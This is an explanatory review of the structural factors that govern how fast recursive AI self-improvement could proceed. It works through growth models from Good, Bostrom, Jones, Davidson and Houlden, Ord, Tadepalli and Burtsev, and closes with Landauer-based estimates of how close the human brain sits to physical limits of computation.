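# Structural factors that set how fast a system can improve its own intelligence

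## What sets the speed of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) does research that yields better AI, which then does the research better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and published scenarios for its length range from minutes to centuries. They differ partly because people make different guesses about money, laws and how companies will behave, and partly because people hold different views of intelligence itself: how far a mind can surpass a human's, how easily a theory of intelligence can be turned into a better machine, and how much a machine must find out before it can improve itself.

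Writers use the main term differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies it very broadly, including to cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reserves it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, even though its model Claude already wrote most of the company's code. The broad sense is more useful for questions of speed, because a loop that includes people also has a speed.

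### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, wrote the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
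3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, its own designs could include a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same in turn, and so could its successors.
5. Machine intelligence would then leave human intelligence far behind, in an "intelligence explosion".

Step 3 assumes that a better machine is possible, although Good thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably". The argument also doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long it takes to arrive. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than its parent, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none is ever as much as 22% more capable than the original machine.

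In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made this gap the central research question, which he framed as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra intelligence a system gains by applying its intelligence to itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but said he was not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per round is therefore separate from the time per round, which Ord calls the generation time.

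Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes, and Good's five steps are not enough to determine which would occur. In a "fizzle", each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing, and self-improvement stalls. In a "combustion", a view he loosely attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single system accounts for more than a small fraction of progress. In an "explosion", one system quickly reinvests its gains and moves far ahead of the others.

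### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to organise the question in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a formula:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. With invented units:

The speed of a system's self-improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to improve. If effort is 100 and recalcitrance is 50, the system improves by 2 units a month. If effort then doubles to 200 but recalcitrance quadruples to 200, improvement slows to 1 unit a month.

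The second project puts in twice the effort and moves at half the speed.

In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace observed that the formula is true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything without a claim about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves. Bostrom expected effort to rise once human-level AI attracted interest and money, and to rise faster after "crossover", the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady around the human level. He concluded that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months to years) was more likely than a slow one (decades or centuries).

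Grace did not think the argument held, and her doubts centred on how a project would reach crossover. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible, because a tool has to take over most of its makers' work before the loop matters much.

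Bostrom's fastest scenario, a takeoff lasting minutes to days, now looks implausible. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) judged such a takeoff very unlikely, partly because training a new frontier model takes about three months. They still considered a rapid rise over months a serious possibility.

### A unit for intelligence

The example above uses invented units because nobody has real units for intelligence. Ord distinguishes two difficulties. First, researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some equate it with a broad set of capabilities, while the AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new ones. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine what number to give each system. For example, chess programs have gained points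 on Elo, the standard chess rating, at a roughly steady rate. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this point as an objection to the intelligence explosion. It is a good objection to loose talk of exponential intelligence, but it gives little reason to expect a slow takeoff, because the date when a machine can do a year's research in a day is the same on either scale.

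Most quantitative work therefore uses a stand-in called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. AI can improve through software (training algorithms, data and techniques applied after training) or through hardware (better chips or more of them), and effective compute puts both on one scale. Software that needs half the computing power for the same result counts the same as twice the chips. Davidson and colleagues, using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, put recent growth at about 4.2 times a year from computing power and 3 times from algorithms. Together, these increase effective compute slightly more than tenfold each year. A thousandfold increase had produced an improvement roughly the size of the one between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

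Effective compute is a useful measure because a doubling means the same thing at every level and researchers can estimate it from data. Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, then estimates how much less training compute newer software needs to reach a given score. Effective compute also connects directly to the self-improvement loop, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

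Ord argues that a model of rising efficiency describes an explosion of labour, with more and cheaper workers who need not be any smarter. He treats such models as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. But they can also overestimate progress. Current training methods depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of systems excel at tasks without a clean check.

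Researchers have not settled how to measure models' capabilities, and in late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about it. Pachocki (2026), of OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data but objected that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This omission is large, since *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated that among openly released reasoning models, capability at a constant perplexity still rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

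### Structural factors and circumstances

The speed of takeoff depends partly on budgets, staff, regulation and secrecy. These vary with who builds the system and when, and a government or a company can change them. The speed also depends on structural factors, which are facts about intelligence that stay the same whoever builds the system and whatever their budget.

Structural factors are not always easy to separate from circumstances. For example, the number of chips an informative experiment needs is structural, although the number a company owns is a circumstance. In Bostrom's formula, which divides effort by recalcitrance, recalcitrance is mostly structural, while effort before crossover depends mostly on circumstances. After crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so effort also comes to depend mostly on structural factors.

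Regulation and conflict can still slow progress. Davidson and colleagues excluded both when they estimated how likely progress is to accelerate, and noted that the true likelihood is therefore lower. But extra funding does not always speed progress up. Grace looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little trace of the surge in the curves of technical progress, some of which were almost straight. This is one example, which she did not pursue, but it is what one would expect where the difficulty of the problem sets the pace.

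Headroom is the distance between a given level of ability, usually the human one, and the best that is possible. More headroom allows a longer takeoff and, Davidson and colleagues argue, a faster one, because an accelerating loop of self-improvement can gather speed for longer before it reaches its limits. With little headroom, even a powerful loop soon stalls. Davidson and colleagues guess, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the human brain. Good seems to have assumed plenty of headroom, since he thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at only double the cost. The effective limit is the point past which nobody can in practice improve the software or hardware further, and it may be lower than the theoretical limit. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall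 far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power.

How easily theory turns into working improvements depends on the intelligibility of intelligence, meaning the extent to which efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles. If it does, a single insight might yield a large gain at once. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be very low if one last key idea arrived when everything else was ready. Grace replied that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project. If intelligence is instead a collection of many special-purpose solutions, progress comes in small steps. Anthropic's account of its own field is closer to this second picture. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, arrive years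 apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Low intelligibility pushes towards a slower takeoff, though less strongly than it once seemed to. Claude is already good at this sort of work, but each small step still needs its own test.

The last factor is how much a system must know, or find out, before it can improve itself. A system that needs an experiment for every improvement can improve only as fast as it can run experiments, whereas one that could work out improvements by thought alone would be limited only by how fast it thinks. The more a system has to learn by experiment, the slower the takeoff. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet. Grace asked why it would not have read most of it already, on the way to human level. Language models support her point, since developers train them on enormous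 bodies of text from the start. Systems therefore gain most of what that reading could contribute before takeoff begins, and they still have to find out what nobody has written down. Good expected his machine's designers to need "speculation, theory, and experiment", and a machine that took over the design work would also need experiments.

### Sandberg's list

The futurist Anders Sandberg made an early attempt to list the factors that limit the speed of self-improvement. At a workshop on intelligence explosions, he had noticed how confident people were about this speed and how much they disagreed. He asked an email list which factor would limit it most, and offered seven candidates: the economic growth rate, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware demands relative to available hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

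The list includes both circumstances and structural factors. Growth and investment are circumstances. Empirical information is the knowledge factor, and software complexity affects how easily theory can be turned into a better system. Bandwidth and light-speed delays limit how large and fast a mind can physically be, so they are part of headroom. Hardware fits both categories, because its supply is a circumstance and the demand for it is structural.

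*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that none of these is likely to be a serious bottleneck. The argument depends heavily on its starting assumption of a machine that can understand its own design and keep up with the researchers in an AI laboratory. The paper argues persuasively that money would not be a bottleneck, since such a machine would attract investment and governments would do all they could to get ahead of one another.

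Their conclusion covers a wide range of speeds, though. They considered a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, and would call it an explosion even if it took a century. They also distinguished faster thought from deeper thought, and conceded that deeper thought might face fundamental limits that nobody understands, which is the question of headroom again. They relied on faster hardware as the more dependable route.

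Loosemore and Goertzel had the most trouble with experiments. For them, the key question is how much of the research speeds up when more intelligence is applied to it. Some physical experiments may take a fixed amount of time, however intelligent the researcher. Loosemore and Goertzel thought a clever enough machine might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, because it could learn what it needed from a much smaller and quicker test. But they admitted that no one could fully understand this factor ahead of time, even though their article had promised a clear refutation of the sceptics.

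## How the factors enter the equations of growth

### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, which he called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and fifty such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

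Chalmers listed three ways the thesis might fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, each gain may be smaller than the last, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He replied that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over perhaps a hundred steps. It can also apply to a single ability rather than to intelligence as a whole. If gains in programming ability lead to further gains in programming ability, then abilities that rise with it will also grow rapidly, but abilities unconnected with it will not.

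The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The objection is fair, because determining whether gains are proportionate requires a quantitative model.

### From the thesis to an equation

Let A stand for a system's capability and dA/dt for the rate at which it rises. The simplest model of self-improvement makes this rate depend on A itself:

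dA/dt = k A^m

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent m describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

- If m is below 1, doubling A less than doubles its rate of growth. Capability keeps rising, but every doubling takes longer than the last. With m = ½, A eventually grows as the square of time.
- If m is exactly 1, growth is exponential and all doublings take equally long. The proportionality thesis leads here, provided that every generation of machines also takes equally long to build.
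- If m is above 1, every doubling is quicker than the last. With m = 2, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of the second year.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. When m is above 1, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians also call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must stop applying before the date of the asymptote, but it can still fit the growth well up to the point where it stops applying.

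### When AI supplies the labour

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that breaks the pace of research into parts people can try to estimate. Several recent models of AI self-improvement start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of its software. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

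If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially anyway because it had allowed the population to grow, and with it the number of researchers.

AI changes the calculation because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, where C is computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

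dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore m = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, called m here. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use it for the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. In the equation above, this is λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1, but they differ elsewhere, since m = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, then r is 1.2 and m is only 1.05. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before, whereas mistaking r for the exponent would give 13%.

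### Adding a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all the work of AI researchers while the supply of chips stays constant. They treat research as a mix of thinking and experiments and give each a weight of one half, a choice that depends on how far labour can replace experiments. Only the thinking grows as software improves, so this weighting halves the effect of extra labour. With λ = 0.6, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. They call the exponent p. Their median for r is 1.2, which they reached by adjusting estimates of past returns to research.

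They also gave software an effective limit. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the limit. The time needed for each doubling then follows a short rule:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Davidson and Houlden estimate the headroom at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, partly from a comparison with human learning and partly by guesswork. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so they equate this range with 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. They assume four doublings a year, which converts their median of 11 years to 44 doublings.

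If r starts at 1.2 and p is 0.3, the first doubling shortens the next by about 3%. The effect then weakens as r falls. After about 7 of the 44 available doublings (one sixth), r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. If r starts at 2.4, it stays above 1 for 58% of the doublings. Applying the rule step by step gives the following results, with p at 0.3 throughout.

| Starting r | Doublings to the effective limit | Doublings before r falls below 1 | Fastest pace, compared with the start |
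|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 44 | about 7 | 1.16 times |
| 1.2 | 88 | about 15 | 1.33 times |
| 2.4 | 44 | about 26 | 7.9 times |
| 2.4 | 88 | about 51 | 58 times |

Doubling the headroom makes the acceleration last twice as long, which roughly squares the total rise in pace. A 1.16-fold rise becomes about 1.35-fold, while a 7.9-fold rise becomes about 62-fold. More headroom therefore makes a takeoff much faster only if the returns to research are well above 1. It does not change whether progress accelerates at the start, or by how much the first doubling shortens the next.

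At the median values, most of the speed comes from an initial jump, and the loop itself adds little. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Since they credit software with half of recent AI progress, software alone would have to improve six times as fast to deliver three years of overall progress in one, and the median jump already exceeds that.

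The simulation was then run many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. About 60% of the runs produced at least three years of progress within one year, and about 20% produced at least ten. Extra chips would add to this progress. Ten years of progress in one year was more likely in a variant where AI takes over research gradually.

When Davidson posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader objected that the effective limit was close to a pure guess. The reader asked, for example, why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could not yield a gain of 3 million times, when the paper allows for 3 to 30. Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than his range and that very dramatic outcomes therefore deserve more probability. He maintained that the range still carries some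 information, because ten orders of magnitude is already more than many technologies have ever gained.

Davidson also reran the simulation after raising the upper bound on gains beyond the human brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, so the 60% figure doesn't depend much on the guess about headroom. It depends more on the initial jump, which is uncertain because the estimate comes largely from small surveys of researchers and rough models. The chance of ten years of progress in one rose by about ten percentage points, so the 20% figure depends heavily on headroom.

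### Growth without a vertical asymptote

If there were no ceiling, every system with m above 1 would head for a vertical asymptote. Ord showed that this result depends on the convenient choice of a power of A. He replaced the power with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A). At capability A, a small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

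t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows, the curve has a vertical asymptote at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the total is infinite, the curve has no vertical asymptote, however steeply it climbs.

Under the equation dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date, unlike growth towards a vertical asymptote. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A might rise from 10 to 100 in one period, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the one after. Growth could follow this pattern if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case, since a little duplicated effort could easily change the growth pattern.

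Growth of this kind becomes much more likely in a model that includes the generation time. An improvement to an AI system takes time to arrive, so capability rises in steps. Suppose that A starts at 1 and f(A) = A², with time measured in months. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after exactly one month. If each improvement instead takes a month to arrive, A is 2 after one month, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes 3 million after the fifth. A stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

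An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proved that a model with separate rounds has an asymptote exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper bound. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding 1 in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on would be enough, because their sum has no upper limit.

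Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. If the generation time reaches a minimum while each generation still adds a constant percentage, growth is faster than exponential only while automation is shortening the generations. It then becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off near the effective limit.

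Davidson and Houlden also considered training time. In one variant of their simulation, training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and some of the software improvements go towards shortening it. This barely changed their results. However, the variant sets no minimum training time. If progress became 58 times as fast, as in the last row of the table above, a three-month training run would have to take about a day and a half. A minimum would matter most in the fastest scenarios.

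A takeoff can be fast without an asymptote. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. His result matters more for how people interpret the evidence. If a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, its growth is faster than exponential, but it has no asymptote if the pattern continues. Data from a limited period can't show whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on what happens at every later level of capability. Ord suggests tracking generation times directly, perhaps with governments requiring leading AI companies to report them.

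The scale of measurement can also create an asymptote. A system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability at the tasks in question reaches 100%, even though it may still lack other abilities.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement, including those that make each researcher smarter, into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers. This is a weak point, because ordinary researchers may be unable to match an exceptional one, however many of them there are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the conversion always held, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

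Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, each of which AI either can or cannot do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with each unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

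As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for improvements getting harder to find. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ (mu) measures how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The symbol σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one determines how fast progress is in the long run. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but progress is held back by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, AI spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the supply of research labour doesn't grow fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty.

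Tadepalli combined several estimates of progress on fixed tasks to get efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year. The number of research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year. These rates imply efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Combined with an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, this gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that length is what makes a research task hard for AI. If AI also struggles with some short tasks,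 such as judging which of two ideas is more promising, the true figure is lower.

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The input ranges simply span the published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a forecast. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop progress from accelerating even if both returns were above 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result than the 49%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

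Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 and Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 are both close to the threshold. Ord points out that small differences near such a threshold lead to very different outcomes, and the available measurements are too rough to show which side a system is on.

### Delay and a hardening frontier

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines diminishing returns, delay and a ceiling in one model. It centres on a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

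reproduction number = closure × gain ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a more capable AI could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of this gain that gets through testing, approval and training into the next system. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

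Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If closure, gain and hardening stay constant and improvements take effect without delay, Burtsev's model becomes Jones's equation with AI labour. Closure times gain replaces λ, hardening replaces β, and the reproduction number equals r, the returns to research. Burtsev's paper also uses the symbol r, but for the basic productivity of research.

Spending more on research speeds up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number. More funding can therefore produce rapid progress that doesn't sustain itself, and a self-sustaining loop can at first look like ordinary progress. The delay matters more as research speeds up. During each delay, a small lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number, however much effort goes in. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the lead can't double faster than every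 six months.

The model also has a frontier that the current approach to AI can't pass. Hardening rises without limit as a system nears this frontier, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 and the burst of acceleration ends. A scientific breakthrough can move the frontier outwards and set off another burst. Takeoff might then consist of several rapid periods separated by slower ones. The smooth decline of r in Davidson and Houlden's simulation cannot produce this pattern.

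Burtsev illustrated this with scenarios that all use a delay of six months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, is halfway to the frontier, and superintelligence is at 80%. Without feedback from AI to research, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years. With weak feedback, the reproduction number never reaches 1, so the loop never sustains itself, but the step still shortens to 53 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes less than six months. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to show the range of possible behaviour, and nobody has measured the real strength.

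### Where each structural factor enters

The table below matches the structural factors to the parameters of these models. The intelligibility of intelligence has no parameter of its own, but it affects both how quickly improvements get harder to find and how often a single idea advances the frontier.

| Structural factor | Parameter | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Number of doublings before r reaches zero (Davidson and Houlden); distance to the frontier (Burtsev) | More headroom makes an acceleration last longer, and raises its top speed greatly only if r starts well above 1 |
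| How quickly improvements get harder to find | β; hardening | A higher value lowers both r and m |
| Intelligibility of intelligence | β, and sudden moves of the frontier | A few simple principles would allow large jumps; many special-purpose solutions would mean small steps |
| How much a system must find out by experiment | The weight of experiments in research; the minimum generation time (Ord) | More reliance on experiments lowers p and r, and slow experiments limit how short each round can be |
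| How far research can proceed in parallel | λ | A lower value means that extra AI researchers add less |
| How readily AI masters the remaining research tasks | μ and σ (Tadepalli) | If either is too low, tasks that only people can do hold back the rest |

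## How close the human brain is to the physical limits of computation

Physics sets some of the limits on how far hardware can improve. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and no signal travels faster than light. A machine produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface, and its parts can't be smaller than a few atoms.

The most extreme limits are too remote to be useful. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers) a second, but its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. The energy cost of erasing information gives a much lower and more informative limit.

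### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this cost in 1961, and most physicists accept it. The reasoning has four steps.

1. A bit is either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0, whatever it was before, so two possible states become one.
2. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the machine and its surroundings, taken together, end up with fewer possible arrangements. If the machine has half as many, the surroundings must have at least twice as many.
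3. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. Doubling the number adds k ln 2.
4. At temperature T, adding that much entropy to the surroundings takes an amount of heat equal to T times the increase.

energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit in the brain takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, the product of Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), body temperature (about 310 kelvin) and ln 2 (0.693). The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum. This figure is generous, because most estimates of the brain's power lie between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of that power goes to upkeep rather than signalling.

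A single operation can erase many bits. A computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts would allow at most about 9 × 10^20 such operations a second. Real multipliers also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an efficient digital design that erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 a second.

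Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. A machine that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in theory compute while erasing almost nothing. Engineers call this reversible computing, and nobody has made it practical.

### Estimates of the brain's computation

Carlsmith estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match the brain's performance, given the right software, rather than how many the brain itself performs. His main method starts from the synapses, the junctions between neurons, which together pass on roughly 10^14 signals a second. Several of the experts he consulted thought that 1 to 100 operations per signal would be enough to cover learning. This kind of reasoning, which also includes the operations needed for the signalling itself, gave him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought it more likely than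 not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

Carlsmith checked this range against computer vision. An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second, roughly as many as a person can recognise, needs about 10^10 operations a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gave a range of 10^12 to 10^20.

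The table below divides the number of operations that Landauer's limit allows on 20 watts by the number that would match the brain.

| Bits erased per operation | Maximum operations per second | Gap if 10^13 match the brain | Gap if 10^15 do | Gap if 10^17 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^21 | 700 million | 7 million | 70,000 |
| 8 | 9 × 10^20 | 90 million | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| 512 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1.3 million | 13,000 | 130 |

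The gap between the brain's energy efficiency and the physical limit is between two and almost nine orders of magnitude. Lower estimates of the brain's computation imply a larger gap, because they mean the brain does less with the same 20 watts. If matching the brain took 10^21 operations a second, either the gap would almost vanish or the brain would have to work in some way that erases fewer bits.

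The energy use of the brain's parts also suggests that the brain is far from the physical limit. Dividing 20 watts by 10^14 synaptic signals a second gives 2 × 10^−13 joules per signal, about 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (Landauer's limit). Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that the physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near this limit. He gives the example of the nerves that carry the signal to kick a leg, which use far more energy than the message requires. This is partly because a nerve is large and has many moving parts, and so needs redundancy. Some living matter is much more efficient. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, use only about ten times the Landauer minimum.

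### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard for judging the brain, because no useful machine of a conventional kind could run near it. He thought the speed of takeoff depended heavily on how close the brain is to the practical limit. If the brain is six orders of magnitude below that limit, hardware could improve by that much after AI matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress decades of progress into a short time. If the brain is already near the limit, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time AI matches it, and takeoff should be slower.

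Cannell counted three costs that the simple calculation leaves out.

Reliable switching takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy per bit. Cannell measured energy in electronvolts (eV), a unit suited to single particles, and Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 eV. A switch that uses so little ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 eV the error rate falls to 1%, and at around 1 eV errors become rare enough for a modern chip.

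A synapse combines an incoming signal with a stored connection strength, which is a more complex operation than flipping a bit. Cannell treated it as an 8-bit multiplication carried out by a flow of charged particles. Because the flow is noisy, eight bits of precision take about 100,000 particles at 0.1 eV each by his calculation, or 10,000 eV per multiplication. For the whole brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

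Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each using 0.1 to 1 eV to pass a bit to the next. The model predicts an energy loss of 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what engineers measure in chips. For the brain's wiring, the model again gives 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, so these energy requirements leave room for an improvement of roughly one order of magnitude in a brain of the same size. He allowed that a smaller brain, which would have shorter wires, might improve by a few orders of magnitude.

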